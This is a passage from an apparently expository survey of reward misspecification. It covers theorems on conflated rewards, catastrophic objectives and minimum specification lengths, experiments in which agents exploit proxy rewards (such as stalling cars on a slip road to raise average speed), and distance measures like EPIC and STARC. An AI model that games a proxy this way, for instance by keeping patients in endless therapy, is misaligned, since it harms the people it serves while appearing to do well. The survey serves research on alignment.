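Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the means a reward of 1. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the averages are as follows.

| What the agent does | Average true reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
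| Always moves | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Picks move or stay at random | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Reaches the means and stays there | −1 | 1 |

The false reward is only 1 per cent as large as the reward for the end, yet the policy that maximises the proxy scores lower on the true objective than any other policy, including one that picks actions at random.

In general, the agent gets stuck if the proxy reward r̂ satisfies both of these conditions:

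r̂(means) > r̂(common)

r̂(means) > [r̂(common) + ε · r̂(end)] / (1 + ε)

The first condition makes the means better than waiting in the common state, and the second makes it better than the whole cycle of waiting, passing through the means and reaching the end. If the common state's proxy reward is 0, the second condition holds when the reward for the means is more than ε/(1 + ε) of the reward for the end. So ε determines how small a false reward can be and still do harm. When ε is small, the agent faces a long wait after each visit to the end, so it gets more reward by staying with the means, even if the reward there is small.

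M matters because of how the false reward usually arises. Marklund and colleagues consider a proxy that mixes a state's reward with its value, where value includes the rewards that the state leads to. They call this conflation, and write it as

c · r̂ + k = (1 − β) · r + β · V*

Here r is the true reward, V* measures how much better than average the future looks from each state under the best policy, and β is the degree of conflation (0 < β ≤ 1). The constants c > 0 and k only rescale the proxy. In the numerical example, V* is 97.1 higher at the means than in the common state and 99.0 higher at the end, so the means is almost as valuable as the end. A β of just over 0.02 is enough to trap the agent at the means. A larger M raises the value of the means, so less conflation is needed to trap the agent.

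The paper's main theorem is that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, produces the worst outcome when M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof uses ε < β/3 and M > 9/β². For β = 0.1, that means ε below 1/30 and M above 900. These bounds are sufficient but stricter than necessary, as the numerical example shows.

Preference data can lead a learning algorithm to conflate reward with value completely. Suppose people choose between two clips by adding the value of each clip's final state to the rewards along the way, while the algorithm assumes they add up only the rewards. If every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states together, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant, even with unlimited data. In the three-state example, an agent trained on that reward gets stuck whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1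 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε is 0.01, so this can happen even when the end is worth only slightly more than the penalty for the means. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value. This explains why the agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* stopped at the top of the ladder, and collecting more choices of the same kind wouldn't have changed that.

The paper gives a more worrying hypothetical case, an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then gradually extends the time. A proxy learned from therapists' choices would probably reward the short abstentions. The agent stops earning this reward when a cured patient stops coming, so it could do best by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

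Not every reward for progress is dangerous. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 method by Ng, Harada and Russell for adding such rewards without changing which policies are best. Their own theorem covers only the three-state example, and they doubt that real proxies fit their definition of conflation exactly. They expect a pair of warning signs to carry over: the end is something the agent can't reach often, and there is an unrewarding but promising state that it can stay in or keep returning to.

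### Experiments with more capable agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports an early systematic test of how capability affects these failures. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn more reward, in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards, trained agents on each, and scored the agents on a true reward not used in training.

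The proxies fall into three types. Misweighting keeps the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. An ontological error uses a different consideration to stand for the same idea, such as average speed for short commutes. A scope error measures the right thing in too small an area. The table shows how the true reward changed as the agents became more capable, mainly through larger neural networks.

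| Environment | Type | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Misweighting | Too small a penalty for health costs | No | No |
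| COVID | Ontological | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Misweighting | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Ontological | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Ontological | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In the four cases with a sudden shift, the agent's behaviour changed once the model reached a certain size, and the proxy reward rose quickly while the true reward dropped. The clearest case is the motorway merge, where the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks learned to let their cars join the main road, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the main road and no longer had to make room. It also lengthened the average commute, because the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

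Other kinds of capability mattered besides size. In *Riverraid*, longer training on the proxy that underweighted smooth movement eventually lowered the true reward, although larger networks hadn't. In traffic, agents that could control their acceleration more finely got about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward. More COVID testing, which gave the agent a better view of infections, had a similar but smaller effect.

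Checking that the proxy correlates with the true reward would not reliably prevent these errors. In most of these environments the two were positively correlated, even after training, and Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation only in the merge with speed as the proxy. Yet proxies with a clearly positive correlation still led agents to lower true reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy, but every detector they tried did poorly on at least one task.

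These experiments are small by today's standards. In the merge task with the speed proxy, the trusted policy had a single layer of four hidden units. But similar patterns have since turned up in language models. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, cite a 2023 paper by Gao and colleagues that measured how the loss from optimising a proxy grows in GPT-3 models, and a 2024 paper by Kwa and colleagues on when training from human feedback is likely to fail catastrophically. Neth reports that Gao and colleagues' curves have the same shape as in the recommender example, with true value rising and then falling. None of this work shows that sudden thresholds, the more alarming part of the 2022 results, are common.

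### How small can a fatal error be?

Cross and colleagues ask whether a designer could prevent disaster by testing an agent's objective before deployment. They assume a test, much stronger than any real one, that guarantees the agent's objective is close to the true one. They call the agent's objective catastrophic if the expected true value falls to the lowest possible level as the agent's optimisation power grows without limit, whatever its method of optimising and whatever state the world starts in.

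If a world has a finite number of states and none is perfect, a catastrophic objective can pass the test when the test allows even one state to be valued wrongly. In the paper's example, an agent controls two railway switches. If both trains go straight, the true value is 0.9. If only one turns, the value is 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which train it is. If both turn, they crash, and the value is 0. The agent's objective assigns the correct value to every outcome except the crash, which it values at 1.

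Cross and colleagues describe a simple optimiser that multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k·g), where g is the state's score under the agent's objective and k is the optimising power, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the four outcomes start equally likely, the expected true values are as follows.

| Optimising power k | With the correct objective | With the crash scored as 1 |
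|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The false number causes a loss of about 0.12 at k = 1, which a designer could easily overlook, but a nearly total loss at k = 50. Twenty switches would have 1,048,576 states, and a test that tolerated one wrong state in a million could miss the fatal one.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* applies similar exponential weighting to a language model's outputs. In one example, training on human feedback lowers the rate of truly acceptable outputs, even though the reward looked predictive during training.

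The states that the designer considers perfect make things a little safer, because a catastrophic objective has to get all of them wrong, as well as at least one other state (assuming that the true objective has at least three different values). In a continuous world, though, no limit on how often the two objectives differ by more than a small amount can rule out catastrophe. Adding a thin enough spike to the true objective at its worst point produces an objective that stays within the limit, and an agent with enough power would find the spike.

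The paper also has a result about trade-offs that is closer to designers' ordinary problems. The agent's objective includes every attribute the designer values and rises with each, but it may trade one for another at the wrong rate. Such an agent moves toward the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the set of possible states is bounded, some objective of this kind will reduce the true value to η or less exactly when the frontier contains a point whose true value is η or less. For example, a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could still serve as many cheap meals as possible to customers who hate them.

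All these theorems concern whether a catastrophic objective exists, not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues say that the spike is unnatural and that they expect most natural objectives to do well under a strict test. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the objectives that training produces, which the paper doesn't supply. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to arguments for AI catastrophe. Some misalignment in AI agents would be unsurprising, but those arguments only work if the agents care far too little about human disempowerment. A mistake about train delays, for example, wouldn't be enough.

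### Which error costs more?

When its conditions hold, the theorem on omitted attributes applies to every proxy that leaves something out, but the theorem on trade-offs shows only that some proxy with the wrong rates would cause the damage. A designer who has left out something important, and whose agent can reduce it a long way, should therefore expect a loss. If the designer has included everything but weighted it wrongly, the loss depends on how wrong the weights are.

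The revenue and well-being example shows the difference when we keep the same resource limit, set both floors at −100, and let the agent fully optimise each of these proxies.

| Proxy | Revenue x | Well-being y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| x + 0.1y | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| x + 0.01y | 4.31 | −2.34 | 1.97 |
| x (leaves out y) | 4.32 | −100 | −95.68 |
| x − y (wrong sign) | 4.32 | −100 | −95.68 |

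Giving well-being a weight a hundred times too small loses less than 5 units, while leaving it out loses more than 100. Even a tiny weight eventually stops the agent from giving up more well-being for almost no revenue. So if a designer knows that something is good but not how much it matters, a rough guess is much better than leaving it out, at least when the agent can measure it. Pan and colleagues' COVID agents fit this pattern. The true reward fell when the proxy left out political cost, but not when it gave health too little weight. Across all nine proxies, only one of the four misweightings lowered the true reward, compared with four of the other five. But nine proxies handwritten by researchers are too few to show much about designers' errors in general.

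The three-state example gives the opposite result. If the designer forgets that the means has a true reward of −1 and gives it a proxy reward of 0, the agent still always moves, and the omission doesn't reduce the true reward. If the designer gives the means a proxy reward of 1, the average true reward falls from 0.97 to −1. The false reward is worse here because it makes a bad state score better than anything else the agent can keep doing, whereas the omission leaves the end as the only thing worth pursuing.

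Getting an attribute's sign wrong leads to the same final state in the table as leaving the attribute out, but the two errors affect a weak agent differently. With both attributes starting at 3, an agent that ignores well-being can use the spare resources to raise revenue, and the true value climbs to 6.58 before falling. An agent with the wrong sign has a reason to reduce well-being from its first step. The wrong sign can therefore do more harm when the agent is weak, but the difference disappears as the agent becomes able to make every profitable trade.

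More capability can help the designer when it makes the intended goal easier to reach, or when something outside the specification limits how far the agent can run down what the designer left out. If a stronger agent could reach the means more easily, so that ε rose from 0.01 to 0.05, a false reward would have to exceed 4.76 to trap it, so a reward of 1 would no longer be enough and the agent would earn a true average of 4.5. An agent whose specification leaves out well-being, but which raises the resource limit from 20 to 1,000, would end with a true value of 9.96 if the floor were 0, well above the 6 it started with. With a floor of −100, it would end at about −90.

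## How much would a designer have to write to make a very capable agent safe?

A designer might try to prevent these failures by writing a longer specification. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues calculate a minimum length for a specification that would keep a very capable agent safe, and conclude that it is far too long for anyone to write. But fairly small changes to a few of their assumptions can shrink this minimum from millions of bits to two or three.

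### From a message to an objective

The paper is about objectives that score outcomes, where an outcome is a whole course of events, such as everything a coding agent will observe while it runs a company's software. The true objective, r*, gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. Marklund and colleagues call an objective consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome, and deontological if it scores the agent's actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

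The designer sends a message of k bits, and the agent builds its proxy, r̂, from it. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer cannot amend the message.

A message of k bits can carry at most k bits of information, and a proxy built from the message can't contain more information about r* than the message did. So k must be at least the mutual information I(r*; r̂). Letting the designer vary the message's length depending on what they want hardly helps. If a proxy needs 2.33 million bits, the average message could be at most 23 bits shorter.

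The remaining problem is how much information a safe proxy has to contain. A proxy with that much information isn't necessarily safe, since −r* would have it too.

### The lower bound

The paper defines "safe" using two reference values. One is contemporary value, V₀, the best expected result of a policy chosen with no information about either r* or the environment. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.

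Primordial value, V̄, is the best expected result when an agent that knows the environment perfectly maximises a reward function containing no information about r*. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximised the scores an untrained network gave its camera images might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. The true reward has a standard deviation of σ̄ when an agent maximises such a function. The designer's safety threshold, V†, lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, and any performance below it counts as catastrophic.

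The theorem also needs a measure of how hard outcomes are to reach. For each possible environment, take the policy most likely to produce a given outcome and note its probability of success. The average of these probabilities over environments is the outcome's attainability. Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome, and let q stand for V̄ + σ̄/2. Theorem 1 says that if the agent's expected true value is at least V†, then

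I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL(Bern(V†) || Bern(q))

Bern(x) is the distribution of a yes-or-no event with probability x, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is

V† · log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) · log₂[(1 − V†)/(1 − q)]

The theorem makes two strong assumptions: that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that knowing what is attainable reveals nothing about what the designer wants.

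Suppose V† is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million. The divergence is 0.5 · log₂(50) + 0.5 · log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits. Multiplying by a million gives a minimum of about 2.33 million bits.

The proof explains why the two factors multiply. If all outcomes are ranked by the proxy, the agent would score highest by producing the first, but on average it can reach any given outcome at most one time in a million. Even in the best case, it is equally likely to end up at any of the top million. For its expected true value to be 0.5, those million outcomes must have an average true reward of at least 0.5, while arbitrary outcomes average at most 0.01. (The proof counts negative rewards as zero, which can raise the average by up to σ̄/2, which is why q includes that term.) Because rewards are independent, information about one outcome doesn't help with another, so the proxy needs an average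 of at least 2.33 bits for each of the million outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues interpret the divergence as the amount of information needed to identify one safe outcome. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, pointing to a safe one takes log₂(100), or 6.64 bits. When q is very small, the divergence is roughly V† times the number of bits needed to point to a safe outcome. They interpret 1/p as the number of safe outcomes the designer needs in a contingency plan, because the agent may have to try many before it finds one it can reach.

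The table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Minimum information in bits |
|---|---|
| V† = 0.5, q = 0.01, p = one in a million | 2.33 million |
| V† lowered to 0.1 | 0.21 million |
| V† raised to 0.9 | 5.51 million |
| q raised to 0.1 | 0.74 million |
| q lowered to 0.001 | 3.98 million |
| p raised to one in a thousand | 2,329 |
| p lowered to one in a billion | 2.33 billion |

Attainability affects the bound most by far. Making outcomes ten times harder to reach multiplies it by ten, while making arbitrary outcomes ten times worse (q from 0.01 to 0.001) less than doubles it.

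A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit, so 2.33 million bits would take at least 2.33 million comparisons. English prose is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit, so a written document would need roughly 400,000 words. That is a lot of work, but a large company could do it. At one in a billion, the document would need about 400 million words.

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for their coding agent. They say specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. But the first factor in the theorem measures the information needed to find some safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description of it. With V† at 0.5, that factor reaches a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, only if q is about 2 to the power of −16 trillion. If arbitrary outcomes differ even slightly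 in value, so that q is 0.01, the factor is 2.33 bits. The theorem provides only a minimum, so a safe proxy might need far more information, but the theorem doesn't establish that it needs terabytes per outcome.

### When different outcomes are equally good

The least realistic assumption in Theorem 1 is that different outcomes have independent rewards. Two runs of a power grid that differ only by one timestamp in a log file count as different outcomes, so knowing that the first is fine would give the agent no reason to think that the second is.

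Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into cells. All the outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, the agent knows which outcomes belong together, and rewards are independent between cells. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the highest attainability of any cell. A cell's attainability is the average probability that the best available policy reaches it.

Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound would probably stay huge. They consider an environment where each policy leads to one definite outcome and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cell is then exactly as hard to reach as any single outcome in it, so sorting outcomes into cells doesn't lower the bound.

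This is the worst case for the designer, because a cell is always at least as easy to reach as its easiest outcome. Suppose instead that each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the others. A cell of 1,000 outcomes then has an attainability of about one in a thousand, and the bound falls to about 2,330 bits. If the cell has a million outcomes, its attainability is 0.63 and the bound is under 4 bits.

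Real cells probably lie between these extremes, and it's hard to say where. Nearly identical outcomes tend to be attainable together, as the paper assumes, but outcomes can be equally good without being similar. A power grid operator would be about equally happy with a year of steady supply through mild weather or through storms, and no single environment makes both attainable. A broad cell such as "the supply stays on and nobody is hurt" could therefore be attainable in most environments even if every particular outcome in it is very unlikely. The theorem uses the most attainable cell, so one such cell is enough to make the bound small.

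The other assumption, that attainability reveals nothing about preferences, is also doubtful. People put a lot of effort into making the things they want attainable, for instance by building hospitals and power stations. Marklund and colleagues' later paper on catastrophic performance gives the example of oxygen, which the Earth has and which people need because they evolved here.

### What the designer and the agent know

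The designer needs a contingency plan only because they have to write the objective before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable. If they could see the attainable outcomes first, and one in a hundred was safe, they could identify a safe one with 6.64 bits. Nearly all of the 2.33 million bits therefore come from fixing the objective in advance. Marklund and colleagues accept that this is a poor way to work and suggest that the agent should keep updating its proxy as it interacts with the designer.

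The theorem covers only objectives that score outcomes, so it also doesn't apply to some very short specifications that are obviously safe. "Do nothing", for example, is usually safe, and it is an instruction about actions. An agent that does nothing won't cure cancer, but the example shows that the difficulty comes from wanting an agent to work out for itself how to achieve a result.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly, which is the most dangerous case. An agent that knows nothing about its environment gets roughly V₀ whatever its proxy contains. Real agents fall between these extremes, and the theorem doesn't establish how much an agent must know before a short specification becomes catastrophic. Developers also often stop training early and deploy a system with frozen parameters. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising an objective in use, although it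 may behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues leave the safety of these systems to future work.

The paper's abstract claims that the results cover any objective from a modern industrial pipeline. This is reasonable for the inequality k ≥ I(r*; r̂), provided the message includes the language model's pretraining text. But a terabyte of text is 8 trillion bits, over three million times the minimum in the worked case. So the bound gives no reason to think a pretrained model lacks the information it needs, and the designer's own prompt or constitution could be short because most of the message is already in the training text.

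We can't conclude from the size of the training data that the problem is solved. Nobody knows how much of that text is informative about r*, and the information can make the agent safe only if it reaches the proxy. A model can accurately predict what its designer would want and still pursue something else. The theorem measures the information in the proxy, which may be much less than the information in the model.

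The broader idea is older than this paper. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) formulated an "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", the claim that virtually any goal leads to human extinction if an agent pursues it to the extreme. The original Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Marklund and colleagues' theorem concerns catastrophic performance, which need not involve extinction. Its advantage is that it has exact conditions, which others can dispute. Nobody seems to have published a reply to the theorem yet.

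### How bad is catastrophic?

In the later paper, Marklund and colleagues criticise their own definition of catastrophe. They first measured bad performance by what a maximally competent agent would achieve if it optimised a reward function unrelated to human preferences. They call this definition "problematic" because it is valid only if such an agent would in fact do terrible things, which depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. They say they used it in an early version of the paper on consequentialist objectives. They have revised that paper since March 2026, but its third version still defines primordial value in this way.

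Their new definition doesn't require predicting what any agent would do. It starts from the baseline value, V^∅, which is the expected return without the agent. It also needs a second value to supply a scale, because a robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline without causing a catastrophe.

Orthogonal value, V^⊥, is the expected return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Formally, the sequence is independent of r* and comes from the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

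V ≤ η · V^⊥ + (1 − η) · V^∅

At η = 0, any performance no better than the baseline qualifies. At η = 1, performance qualifies only if the agent eliminates the whole difference between the two values, which usually consists of the benefits of past and future human effort.

The paper calculates the baseline value and the orthogonal value for a grid of 48 by 48 squares whose edges wrap around. The reward rises near one randomly placed square, the best, and falls near another, the worst. People have already moved the state fairly close to the best square. If no agent arrives, at each step the state moves one square closer with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays put. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the starting square forever would be worth about 4.1, and further human progress adds about 3.7, so the baseline value is about 7.8. The orthogonal value is 0, because a state chosen without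 regard to the designer's wishes is as likely to be near the worst square as near the best.

An agent with an expected return of 3.9 or less is therefore 0.5-catastrophic here. The designer also has much more to lose than to gain. The reward never exceeds 1, so no agent can get a return above 10. A perfect agent would add at most 2.2 to the baseline, while an agent that undid all human progress would subtract 7.8.

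Losing points on a grid may not seem catastrophic, so the paper also considers a person who has spent a long time building a city in *Minecraft*, a video game about building with blocks. In Python, 12 symbols are enough to describe a distribution that picks every arrangement of blocks with equal probability, and an arrangement picked this way would almost certainly contain no city. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that no program of 12 symbols or fewer could describe a city worth having, or the city this person would hate most, in which every building looks like a giant spider. Orthogonal value is therefore very bad but not the worst possible, which fits the usual worry that an AI agent will destroy what people value as a side effect of pursuing something else. The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one that describes the ideal city with a single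 symbol.

Replacing the old definition with the new one would probably not change the number of bits in Theorem 1. If rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, every outcome chosen without information about r* has the same expected reward, whether a powerful agent or a 12-symbol program chose it. The change matters when rewards are not drawn this way, as in the real world, because primordial value then depends on what powerful agents with arbitrary goals would do.

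### Limiting the agent when the specification is short

A designer who can't write enough to make a very capable agent safe could use a less capable agent, or limit how hard it optimises. Theorem 3 in the consequentialist paper, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, shows that this can leave the designer better off than with no information.

The theorem starts from P₀, which gives equal probability to each of the best uninformed policies. The agent then chooses a distribution P over policies to maximise

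λ · (expected proxy reward under P) − KL(P || P₀)

The number λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0, the agent follows P₀ and gets V₀. As λ rises, the agent puts more weight on policies that score well on the proxy, by the same exponential rule as in Cross and colleagues' railway example. By the theorem, for any limit on information, however small, some proxy within the limit and some positive λ give an expected true value above V₀. The theorem holds when there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in true value.

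The proof uses a proxy equal to c · r* plus random noise, where c can be tiny. When λ is just above zero, the expected true value rises at a rate of c times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a little pressure must help. But a proxy with less information has a smaller c, so the designer gains less from each unit of pressure.

An invented example shows how the benefit turns into a loss. An agent has 1,000 policies, of which 500 have a true value of 0.6, 499 have a true value of 0.4, and a ruinous one has a true value of 0. The proxy scores the first 999 correctly but gives the ruinous policy a score of 1. If all the policies start out equally likely, the expected true value is 0.50 at λ = 0, peaks at about 0.55 near λ = 7, and falls to 0.09 by λ = 20.

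Goldilocks' Law guarantees that some amount of optimisation pressure on a suitable proxy will help, but it doesn't show how to find that amount or that proxy, and the gain may be small. The case for limiting optimisation is still fairly strong when the specification is short, because past some point the designer risks a great deal for a small improvement and can't tell from the proxy score where that point is.

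Marklund and colleagues discuss two ways that developers already limit optimisation. Developers penalise a language model for moving too far from its pretrained version during reinforcement learning, or they stop the training early. We can use the same KL divergence to calculate how much protection a penalty can offer. Suppose the original model would cause a disaster with probability one in a million. If training moves the model's distribution over policies by at most 0.1 bits, the probability of disaster can rise to at most about 0.9 per cent. The limit is about 7 per cent at 1 bit and about 30 per cent at 5 bits. These are worst cases, in which all of the allowed change goes towards making the disaster more likely, but a designer who wants a guarantee from the penalty alone has to keep the model very close to where it started. That also limits what the model can achieve, and Marklund and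 colleagues describe reducing the risk without giving up capability as an open problem.

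## How can a designer rank candidate specifications without the true objective?

Even with a limited agent, a designer has to choose among the specifications they can write. The one closest to the true objective may not be the best one to give an agent, partly because closeness between objectives is hard to define and partly because agents have limits of their own.

### When an altered reward works better

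Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the reward an agent learns from and the standard by which someone judges it. They call the standard a fitness function, because they were interested in how evolution might shape an animal's rewards. For a given agent, the optimal reward function is the one that maximises

E[F(h)]

where h is the agent's whole history in an environment drawn at random from some set, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The definition doesn't require the reward to resemble F at all.

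In one experiment, a simulated agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it isn't hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value to every combination of hunger and thirst. Every function that beat the best reward based on hunger alone penalized being thirsty while hungry. Performance peaked when that penalty was 0.04. Some other functions rewarded not being thirsty so much that the agent ate too rarely.

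The penalty for thirst misstates what the experimenters valued, because it treats a means as an end. The same mistake trapped the agent in the three-state example. Here the penalty helped, probably because a slow learner needs some early sign that drinking is worthwhile.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that altered rewards work by making up for an agent's limits. In one experiment, an agent hunts for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The agent can't see a worm until it reaches the same square, and it keeps no record of where it has looked. The designer's reward is 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise. The altered reward is a weighted sum of that reward and a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in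 that place. A search for the best weights gave 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to the bonus.

| Agent | Worms eaten per step | Worms eaten in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Limited agent, designer's own reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Limited agent, altered reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Agent that keeps track of where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The designer's own reward was much worse than no guidance, while a reward based mostly on novelty got the limited agent almost two-thirds of the way to the best result.

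The advantage disappears as the agent improves. In another experiment, Sorg and colleagues let the agent see the worm but varied how many steps ahead it could plan. Once it could plan eight steps ahead, the designer's own reward was optimal. They conjecture that an agent with no limits never gains from an altered reward. A ranking of candidates therefore applies to a particular agent, and a designer who switches to a more capable one should rank them again.

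Both papers score the candidates with an objective the researchers had already written in code. A designer without r* can't do that, but can still judge candidates by the behaviour they produce.

### Expected value under the designer's prior

A designer can score the agent's behaviour by each objective that r* might be, then average the scores. This gives the expectation in the formula for the designer's problem:

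score(m) = Σ P(r_i) · V(m, r_i)

P(r_i) is the designer's probability that r_i is the true objective, and V(m, r_i) is the value, according to r_i, of what the agent does when given m. Because the agent's behaviour depends on m and not on r_i, the designer can simulate each candidate once and score the recorded behaviour under every possible objective. If the environment is also uncertain, the designer should average over environments too, as Singh and colleagues do.

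In the disk-space example, a specification that copied the most probable objective exactly would score −2, while "Delete duplicates only" would score 4.

This method needs a prior and a good forecast of how the agent will read each candidate. If there are many possible objectives, the designer will probably have to sample them, and a small sample can reverse the ranking. Five draws from the disk-space prior would miss the legal duty about a third of the time, and the designer would then conclude that deleting everything was best. More draws would fix that, but they wouldn't help with an objective the designer had never thought of, because its probability in the prior is zero.

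### Distances between reward functions

A designer can compare candidate reward functions without training an agent, but the numerical gap between them is a poor basis for comparison. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant can move it as far from the original as you like without changing any preference between policies. And if you shrink a reward function and its negative towards zero, the gap between them becomes as small as you like, although they still rank policies in opposite orders.

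Potential shaping is another harmless change. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a long run, these additions cancel except for a term fixed by the starting state, so the best policies stay the same.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove these harmless differences before comparing. Their measure, EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), first replaces each reward function R with

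C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here a is the action, and the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Any shaping cancels out in this step. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a chosen range of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

This is 0 for reward functions that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites.

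Even a distance that ignores harmless differences can put candidates in the wrong order. Suppose that each of the 1,000 policies of the invented agent from the discussion of Goldilocks' Law leads to one outcome in a single step. Of these outcomes, 500 are worth 0.6, 499 are worth 0.4 and one is ruinous, worth 0. With coverage spread evenly over the outcomes, the EPIC distances from the true reward are as follows.

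| Candidate | EPIC distance | What a perfect optimiser picks | True value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward multiplied by 10 | 0 | A good outcome | 0 |
| Correct except that ruin scores 1 | 0.16 | Ruin | 0.6 |
| Correct except that 250 of the mediocre outcomes score 0 | 0.31 | A good outcome | 0 |

The candidate that leads to disaster is about half as far from the true objective as the one whose many errors are harmless. This happens because the distance is based on correlation across all outcomes, while an optimiser selects only from those the specification ranks highest.

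Gleave and colleagues do prove that a small enough distance limits the damage. The true value lost by following the best policy for the wrong reward function is at most

16K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true rewards. K is a limit on how many times more often the best policies make any given transition than the coverage distribution does. In the table, the agent makes one outcome in a thousand certain, so K is 1,000. For the candidate that leads to ruin, the formula only guarantees that the loss is below a number well over 1,000, when the agent can't lose more than 0.6. The distance would have to be below 0.0001 for the guarantee to be of any use.

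STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances that also account for how the environment responds to actions. Each distance removes shaping from both reward functions, along with any differences that average out over the possible next states. It then divides each function by its size and measures the gap between the two. Skalse and colleagues prove that this gap bounds worst-case regret from above and below, over all pairs of policies and not only the best ones. They also show that EPIC gives neither bound under their definition of regret. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can give a lower bound in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference and so no policy has any regret. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment in advance.

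These limits make a very small STARC distance reassuring, but they don't guarantee that the nearer of two moderately distant candidates is better. In the table's example, a version of STARC using ordinary Euclidean length gives exactly twice the EPIC distances, so it ranks the candidates in the same order. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an essay by a STARC contributor, includes the question of how the true reward falls as the distance grows, and whether it falls smoothly or sharply.

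EPIC also draws states independently, so it may evaluate a learned reward function on a transition in which a mug jumps from the kitchen to the roof in one step. The reward model's training data contains nothing like this, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that the model's outputs for such transitions will be inaccurate.

The main obstacle is that both distances must be measured from a reference reward. Gleave and colleagues accept that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping reward models trained by different methods or on different data, arguing that a large group is more likely to be right. That is reasonable if the models make independent mistakes. If they all learned from people who had never been shown a file with a legal duty attached, they could agree closely and all be wrong about such files.

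### Agreement with a person's ranking

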